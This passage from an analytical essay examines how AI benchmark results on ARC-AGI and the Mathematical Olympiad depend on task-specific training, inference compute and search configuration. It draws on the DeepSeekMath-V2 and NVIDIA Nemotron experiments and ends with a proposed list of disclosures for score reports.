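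ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its published evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt gives each puzzle as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, though knowing the colours doesn't help to solve a puzzle whose answer is a grid of numbers. Chollet and colleagues say they can't quantify how much this kind of overfitting raises scores.

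o3-preview is a weaker case than these later models. Its disclosed practice set had 300 tasks, far too few for dense coverage, and Chollet said in December 2024 that as far as he could tell OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) shows how hard it is to measure the effect of extra training from outside. The researchers tested five recent models on the 400 public training tasks and on 50 puzzles their team had written. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to use its rule in five other ways, such as writing a program for it or repairing an incorrect example. They passed all five of these tests on 21% to 58% of the public tasks but on only 1% to 8% of the new ones. Their scores for solving the puzzles were also lower on the new tasks.

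Unfamiliarity could explain the drop, but so could difficulty, since the team judged its puzzles harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. The team did not test o3. The study does suggest a sound method for future work, which is to write new puzzles, use human solvers to match them to the old ones in difficulty, and compare a model's scores on the two sets.

### What "general-purpose" can mean

Google said it prepared Deep Think for the Olympiad with proof data, good solutions and general hints. By contrast, OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that there was "nothing that's very bespoke to IMO" in OpenAI's system.

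Noam Brown contrasted the Olympiad project with earlier work on games. He and Wei had both worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also worked on poker. Those systems took years to build, and each could do only one thing. The Olympiad team wanted techniques that OpenAI could use elsewhere, for long thinking, hard-to-verify tasks and parallel compute. Brown said the company had already used these techniques in other systems or planned to.

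OpenAI's claim that its method was general does not rule out specialised weights, because a general method can produce them if the developer applies it to specialised data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also claimed the model was not specifically trained on Olympiad tasks, and noted criticism of the company for giving too little detail about the training data, architecture and cost. Without a description of the data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many Olympiad-style proofs the model was trained on.

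Wei told Sequoia that the ideas had been coming together for about six months and that the final push was to get everything ready for the 2025 Olympiad. The team read many of the model's proofs during testing, and its evaluations showed that the model was better at problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, than at Olympiad problems. A team that tests its model on contest problems will tend to keep changes that help with contest mathematics, even if each change is general-purpose.

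OpenAI's claim that its techniques were "not specific to the Olympiad" is therefore believable if it means that they would work on other subjects. But OpenAI has published nothing to show that its model's weights were no better prepared for Olympiad proofs than an ordinary model's. Google's techniques may have been just as general, since reinforcement learning on proofs is not tied to one contest, so the two companies' training may have differed less than their announcements did.

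*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reasonably answers complaints about preparation by pointing out that human contestants devote far more of their effort to the Olympiad than these systems did. That matters when comparing the systems with students, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether the ordinary model can write such proofs.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model whose training and search are both publicly documented. Training began with 17,503 contest problems, mostly from olympiads and national team selection tests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for these problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

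They first trained a verifier to predict these scores. It learned to score flawed proofs correctly while reporting faults that weren't there, so they trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real. After they added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier.

Then they trained the generator, which writes a proof and grades it. If the format is correct, its reward is

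0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

A generator that writes a worthless proof can score 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but it scores nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. This rewards the model for finding its own mistakes, an ability the search later depends on. The method could in principle be used on any subject with a competent judge, but the training problems were almost exactly what an Olympiad contestant would practise on.

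*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports three levels of inference compute, each on different problems:

| Configuration | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no refinement | 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national league | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects, as graded by DeepSeek's verifier |
| Up to eight attempts in sequence, each revising the last | 31 problems considered for the 2024 Olympiad | Scores rose substantially with more revisions |
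| Full search | 2025 Olympiad | 5 of 6 problems solved, as graded by experts |

The full search starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. Each later round takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its critiques and writes a revised proof for every pair, which makes 512 new proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 checks, a problem that uses all 16 rounds needs about half a million checks.

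The first row of the table is evidence that special training helps even without search, though the evidence is weaker because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading. The other two rows show that the trained model gained from more compute. But the researchers did not report a one-attempt score on the 2025 Olympiad or run an ordinary model through the full search, so nobody can tell how much training and search each contributed to the five solved problems.

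Later work has the same gap. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran a much smaller model, with 30 billion weights, in DeepSeek's search framework and also solved the first five problems, but that model had extra training too. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) trained a model for proofs and still added a loop of checking and revision like Huang and Yang's.

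### NVIDIA's three sets of weights

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) came closer to separating the two causes. They started from the ordinary release of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, and trained two specialist models from it. They trained one to imitate about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and revising proofs, using original proof attempts written by DeepSeek's V4-Pro. They trained the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the ordinary model could sometimes solve.

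All three took part in the 2026 Olympiad:

1. Each wrote 128 proofs per problem, for a total of 384.
2. The two specialists judged every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.
3. If it accepted none, all three models revised the 16 best proofs, using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds in all.
4. Each finalist, at most one from each model, then received 48 judgments, 16 from each set of weights. The system submitted the proof with the highest average.

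The official markers gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than gold required. It solved four problems and got one point on each of the other two. Three of the full solutions came from the first round. The fourth and one of the single points came from the second round, so eight of the 30 points followed one round of revision. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens.

To compare the models, Moshkov and colleagues also had each one do all the writing, judging and revising by itself on 30 other problems. These are the scores out of 210, as graded by three models from other companies:

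| Weights | Accepted proofs after round 1 | Accepted proofs after round 8 | After round 8, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Imitation specialist | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement specialist | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

In the first two score columns, a problem earns no points unless the system accepts a proof. The last column also counts the best remaining proof for each unsolved problem, as the contest system did.

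Special training made a modest difference with the full search. The ordinary model scored 162 points, 90% of the better specialist's score and 86% of the score for all three together. The specialists' lead was proportionally much larger after one round, when the imitation specialist had twice the ordinary model's score.

Training and search partly substitute for each other, so the gain can't be divided into fixed shares. Going from the ordinary model after one round to the imitation specialist after eight rounds adds 113 points of accepted proofs. Training contributes 36 of those points and search 77 if training is added first, but search contributes 111 and training only 2 if search is added first.

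### What the Nemotron figures leave mixed together

Even the first round is large, with 128 attempts per problem and up to 64 checks on each proof. The paper gives no comparable score for a single attempt, but it reports that the reinforcement specialist improved quickly during training on a separate set of 133 proof problems.

The researchers' counting method also makes the later rounds look more important than they were. In a related experiment, they scored the best first-round proof for every problem, accepted or not, and the reinforcement specialist earned 135 points. Its final total on that basis was 180, so about three-quarters of the points were available after one round. This split is rough because the prompts and judging differed somewhat between the two experiments. The ordinary release has no matching first-round figure.

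The specialists' attempts were also much longer. The token totals imply averages of about 80,000 tokens per proof for the ordinary release, 200,000 for the reinforcement specialist and 420,000 for the imitation specialist. Some of the apparent benefit of special weights after one round therefore came from serial compute, because the training had taught the model to work for longer.

The choice of problems probably also put the ordinary release at a disadvantage. Using a preliminary run of that model, the researchers chose ten problems it had never solved and ten it had solved only in the third round or later, so its score was almost bound to start low.

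Training also improved the judges. On a set of 300 difficult proofs, the ordinary model accepted 32% of the incorrect ones when all eight of its judgments had to agree. The reinforcement specialist accepted 12%, the imitation specialist 4.5%, and the two together 1.1%. They also rejected most of the correct proofs, but a rejected proof could still be revised, whereas accepting a false one ended the search. Each model judged its own work in the main comparison, so the scores reflect both better writing and stricter judging.

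Adding a differently trained model also raised the score more than extra attempts by the same model. Doubling the reinforcement specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score from 135 to 139. Using about the same number of extra tokens for 64 attempts by the imitation specialist raised the score to 159, because that model could solve problems the other could not. The researchers did not test the system without its final 48 judgments, so the contribution of that stage is unknown.

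### How far this applies to the closed systems

The Nemotron shares can't be assumed to hold for Google's or OpenAI's 2025 systems. The ordinary Nemotron came out a year later, and a general model in 2026 may have had as much proof training as a specialist in 2025. Google's and OpenAI's searches may also have been much larger or smaller than Nemotron's.

Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the 2025 Olympiad problems with public models, so a score of 35 did not require weights specially prepared by Google or OpenAI. The released Deep Think scored only at bronze level, although Google described its training in nearly the same terms as the gold version's. That kind of proof training was therefore not enough for gold without the right configuration, unless Google also weakened the weights when it made the model faster.

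o3-preview is further from these experiments, since its extra compute went into independent attempts at grid puzzles and, as far as anyone knows, it did not revise them. The Nemotron results are a reason to expect that practice and compute overlap there too. They give no estimate of how many of the 75.7 or 87.5 points came from the 300 tasks.

### The two-by-two test

Four scores would settle the matter for each system: the ordinary weights and the specially trained weights, each in a small and a large configuration. For o3-preview, half of them exist:

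| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 300 ARC tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Same training without those tasks | Not tested | Not tested |

If OpenAI has a suitable model, the missing 6-sample run would cost $2,680 at ARC Prize's current estimate. ARC Prize's wording suggests that such a model existed. If the puzzles were mixed into o3's general training, as the OpenAI employee said, OpenAI might have to repeat part of that training to make one.

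The 100 semi-private tasks are too few to detect anything but a large effect. If the two versions disagreed on 20 of them, a gap of up to about nine points could be due to chance. Adding the 400 public evaluation tasks would reduce that margin to about four points.

If a version of o3 without ARC training came within a few points of both existing scores, the training would have contributed little and the critics would be wrong. If that version did much worse with 6 samples but caught up with 1,024, the training would mostly have saved compute. A large gap at both sample counts would mean that the headline scores depended on ARC training, and that readers should not expect them from an otherwise similar model without it.

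For Google, the ordinary weights would be those of the same Gemini model before its extra proof training, and the small configuration would be a single chain of thought. Both versions of Gemini should get the same prompts and token budgets. The same separate judge should choose the proofs from both, so that better selection isn't mistaken for better proof writing. Six problems are too few, so the test would need several dozen new ones, marked by independent people.

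The effect of extra training is hardest to test in OpenAI's system because the company says there was no special training to remove. OpenAI would have to train a comparison model by the same method but without the Olympiad-style proofs. If that model still wrote gold-level proofs, the claim that the method is general would hold in the strongest sense.

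## What a score report must state for each use

People also disagree about headline scores because they use them for different purposes. A buyer uses them to choose a product, a forecaster to judge the pace of progress, and an assessor to estimate what a model could do for a well-funded user. Even when they quote the same score, they need different facts about the run that produced it.

### Who needs which score

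Buyers need a score for the product on sale, at the settings they will use. Companies often publish a higher score. OpenAI states below its results for GPT-6 Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." On an index of nine tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium, which is the default, and 43 at low. It took 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort, compared with 6.6 minutes at medium, and wrote three times as many tokens.

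*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested products the way a buyer would use them, by giving Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to three companies' public chat websites, at standard thinking settings where the site offered a choice. It also gives the test dates, 2 April to 18 May 2026, because a company can change a chat product without renaming it. Of these products, GPT-5.5 Thinking did best, scoring 59.3% on expert-level questions. The strongest configuration tested, from a higher product tier, reached only about 63%, so a buyer can see that the more expensive product adds less than four points for this kind of work.

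A forecaster needs to attribute each score to the weights and configuration together, because a trend means little if the configuration changes between scores. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "scored just 7.8%". That is a gain of 92 points, but Astra ran with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and Sol did not. A Hacker News commenter quoted OpenAI's estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with the better software. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. The gain was therefore about 70 points with the better software, or 55 with the standard software if ARC Prize had not changed it between the two tests. Both gains are very large, but a forecaster who extrapolates from 92 points counts a change of software as progress in the model.

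An assessor needs to know what a model's weights can do, and a product's score can understate this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable went on public sale. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%, according to R&D World (2026). Fable scored lower because a safety classifier sometimes interrupted it and handed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who stole the weights could run them without the classifier, so the relevant score for an assessor is 88.0%, even though a buyer of Fable would get 84.3%.

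Outside testers of Fable had to choose between these two purposes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some ran a "pure" evaluation, which tried to exclude the older model's influence, and others ran a "practical" one, which included refusals and fallbacks. In Anthropic's coding tool, testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a product will perform as well as an assessor's score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards. The version on sale at launch refused to write such attacks, so a security company could not have bought that performance.

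### Ten things to disclose

A report that serves all three users has to state:

- **Weights:** the exact version tested, and whether customers receive the same one.
- **Related training:** what practice material the model had, and how close it was to the scored tasks.
- **Samples:** the number of attempts per task, including any that the company's own software makes out of sight.
- **Tokens per sample:** all of them, including reasoning that users can't read.
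- **Selection rule:** how the attempts became one answer, and whether a person or another model helped to choose.
- **Feedback:** anything that told the model during the run whether it was right.
- **Price and date:** the rate used, and when it applied.
- **Elapsed time:** from receiving the task to returning the answer.
- **Failed or unreported runs:** timeouts, blank answers and earlier attempts that the company did not publish.
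- **Grader:** who marked the answers, and who paid them.

For the four headline results, the record is as follows. The o3-preview figures are for the semi-private tasks.

| | o3-preview, 6 samples | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Gold Deep Think | OpenAI's Olympiad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Never sold | Never sold | Link to the subscriber version unclear | Unnamed experimental model |
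| Related training | About 300 ARC tasks | About 300 ARC tasks | Proofs and solutions; amount never disclosed | "General-purpose"; data never disclosed |
| Samples | 6 | 1,024 | Never disclosed | Never disclosed |
| Tokens per sample | About 56,000 | About 56,000 | Never disclosed | Never disclosed |
| Selection rule | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | Model combined its drafts; details never disclosed | Never disclosed |
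| Feedback | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Price and date | $26 per task, at o3-pro's price, December 2025 | $4,560 per task, at the same price | Never disclosed | Never disclosed |
| Elapsed time | 1.3 minutes per task | 13.8 minutes per task | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two 4.5-hour sessions |
| Failed or unreported runs | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | No answer to problem 6; other runs never disclosed |
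| Grader | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | IMO coordinators | Former medallists hired by OpenAI |

The missing figures matter most to the forecaster and the assessor. Without a token count, a forecaster can't tell whether a later gold took more or less computation than the 2025 golds, and an assessor can't estimate what it would cost someone else to repeat the run. The figures mattered less to a buyer in 2025, because no Olympiad system was for sale.

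### The case for a curve

A score at one level of compute does not show what the score would be at another. If a report plots score against compute, a buyer can find the score achievable within a budget, a forecaster can compare two models at the same compute, and an assessor can see the score at the highest compute tested. McFadyen and colleagues add that the low-compute end also matters for safety, because it shows what people with few resources could do.

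A curve also shows differences that a single point can miss. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5's score on FrontierCode Diamond, a difficult programming test, rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. Fable 5's lead therefore grew from about six points at low effort to about 25 at maximum.

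The slope at the end of the curve shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million has a slope of 6.6, so its 62% is better read as a lower bound. They call growth weak if the slope is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, that is three attempts in a thousand, so chance can easily decide which side of the line a model falls on.

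From their experiments, in which the benefit of extra compute varied widely between tests, McFadyen and colleagues draw three recommendations:

1. Report capability over a range of inference compute. Where possible, say whether the extra compute solved new tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably, or neither.
2. Treat the rules on resubmission, feedback and parallel attempts as part of the test's design. State them, and justify them by the use the test is meant to represent.
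3. When comparing generations of models, use the same rules and the same wide range of budgets. Newer models often pull ahead only at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate progress.

### What a curve costs and what it can miss

The institute's limits allowed about 55 billion tokens per model across its five main tests, nearly ten times what o3-preview's larger run used on the semi-private tasks. Most attempts stopped early because the model had solved the task or begun repeating itself, but few testers could risk using the full allowance.

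Some curves take much less compute to produce. The institute recorded when each long attempt first reached its best answer, so one set of long attempts also supplied all the points for shorter attempts. A curve drawn this way can't fall, however, because a right answer still counts even if the model later abandons it.

Testing on short questions takes even fewer tokens. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran each model on 820 problems five times, using about 56 million tokens per configuration. They varied the thinking level of 11 models across 35 configurations, for a total of about 2 billion tokens, roughly a third of o3-preview's larger semi-private run. The choice of settings within one family of models mattered at least as much as the choice of family. They therefore rank "test-configurations" rather than models, and call testing each model in a single configuration "increasingly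 misleading".

Effort labels on the horizontal axis are also a problem, because they don't measure compute. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra with the standard software, the run at maximum effort scored far higher than the run with no reasoning effort but cost less, $26,098 compared with $49,791. A game takes many moves, so more reasoning per move probably saves money by reducing the number of wasted moves. Artificial Analysis found the opposite pattern on its index, where the average cost per task rose from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at maximum.

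Token counts are a better measure, but outsiders usually have to rely on the supplier's figures. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses the token counts that each company's interface reports. If a product runs several attempts in parallel but reports the tokens from only one, it will appear too far to the left on the curve. Even an accurate count doesn't show how much computation each token takes, which depends on the size of the model.

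Dollar costs have these problems too, and they also depend on business decisions. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that delivers up to twice the speed at twice the price, so the same answer can have two different costs. Revisions to o3-preview's cost changed it by a factor of ten, even though the tokens stayed the same. A report that gives the number of tokens, the price per token and the date lets readers recalculate the cost when the price changes.

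McFadyen and colleagues' curves are also lower bounds, because they used only one fairly simple scaffold.

### How testers report scores in 2026

ARC Prize now follows much of the list. In November 2025, it launched a programme that certifies scores on its hidden tasks, and an outside academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result. Under its testing policy, it publishes models' answers to public tasks and, if it leaves out an effort level, explains why. Its leaderboard charts plot score against cost, and the notes mark which costs are provisional and based on another model's price.

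The policy still leaves gaps. ARC Prize uses a single run, so readers can't see how much a score would vary across runs. All twelve Astra runs it published cost more than its $10,000 limit, from $17,332 to $49,791, and neither the policy nor the Astra post explains the exception. AI companies help fund ARC Prize, which says that donors have no say in what it tests or publishes and that staff with an interest in a company stay out of decisions about it.

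Other testers have also stopped giving each model a single score. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's five effort levels on separate lines, with the time and tokens for each. Epoch AI puts the setting in the model's name, as in "Claude Opus 4.6 (max)".

Evaluators treat failed runs differently, and the best treatment depends on how the score will be used. ARC Prize marks unanswered tasks as wrong. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results distorted by persistent failures. Patel and colleagues treat an answer cut off by a technical fault as missing. In their tests, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's responses at its highest setting failed, which pulled its plain average below that of the next setting down. Their statistical model restored the expected order. A buyer should prefer ARC Prize's rule, because a timeout is a failure for a customer, while an assessor should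 prefer to exclude faults that a determined user could fix.

MathArena, the group that tested public models on the 2025 Olympiad, checks its set-up by trying to reproduce the developer's reported result. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), it publishes its own result only after explaining or resolving any difference. It also arranged for the official jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest, a university competition, to mark a model's proofs without knowing that a model had written them. This removes a possible source of bias that remained in both Olympiad results.

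### What the developers' own reports say

OpenAI discloses that it reports maximum scores, so the setting can differ from one test to the next. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from high effort, while it scored 98.6% at maximum effort. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results adds a small upward bias. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent chance error of about 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average. OpenAI also says that it ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

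Anthropic's account of Fable 5 is more uniform. Digital Applied reports that, unless Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says otherwise, the scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort with default sampling. The card's changelog shows that, two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the setting for Fable's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort".

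Google DeepMind labels its Gemini 3 Deep Think scores pass@1 unless it says otherwise. Again, this label doesn't count any parallel attempts within a single answer. For competing models, it mostly used the developers' own figures at the highest reasoning settings.

Google DeepMind's later comparison table for Gemini 4 Carbon gives one score per model and test, with no column for effort or cost. It lists Astra's maximum-effort score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points behind Carbon's 59. At the default setting, Astra would have been seven points behind.

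Google had given more detail in its 2025 notes to an earlier comparison. It explained that, where a test had two scores, the higher one for xAI's Grok models "uses majority voting with n=64". It also said that its own multiple-attempt result on a software test came from generating several attempts and having the model re-score them. Notes this short would have filled the selection-rule row for every system in the table above.

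### Checking without publishing

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. A full token count, with the running time, would help rivals estimate what a model costs to run. A description of how agents share work could let rivals copy the method. Publishing complete transcripts can also expose hidden test questions, which is why ARC Prize releases answers only for its public tasks.

These reasons are weaker for some items on the list. Rivals would gain little from learning that no person chose among the drafts, or that the tested weights differ from those of the model on sale.

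For the rest, an independent body could inspect the evidence in confidence and publish only its findings. ARC Prize already signs confidentiality agreements with the companies it tests, though mainly to protect its own tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview supplied by Anthropic, and McFadyen and colleagues specify which of two versions produced their results. The IMO's coordinators had no comparable access.

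Such a body could confirm whether two sets of weights are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes that change if any number in the weight files changes. It could read the run's logs and report the total tokens to the nearest power of ten, which would distinguish ten parallel attempts from ten thousand without revealing the company's exact costs. It could also certify that the selection rule used no answer key, and watch the company repeat the run on new problems.

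A hash shows only whether the files match. Companies often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash, and Patel and colleagues found that this can affect scores. The body would then have to test both versions. It also could not find earlier runs that a company had left out of the logs. Catching those would require the company to register its system and method before the contest, as Terence Tao requires before he will comment, and to agree that the result would be published whatever it was.
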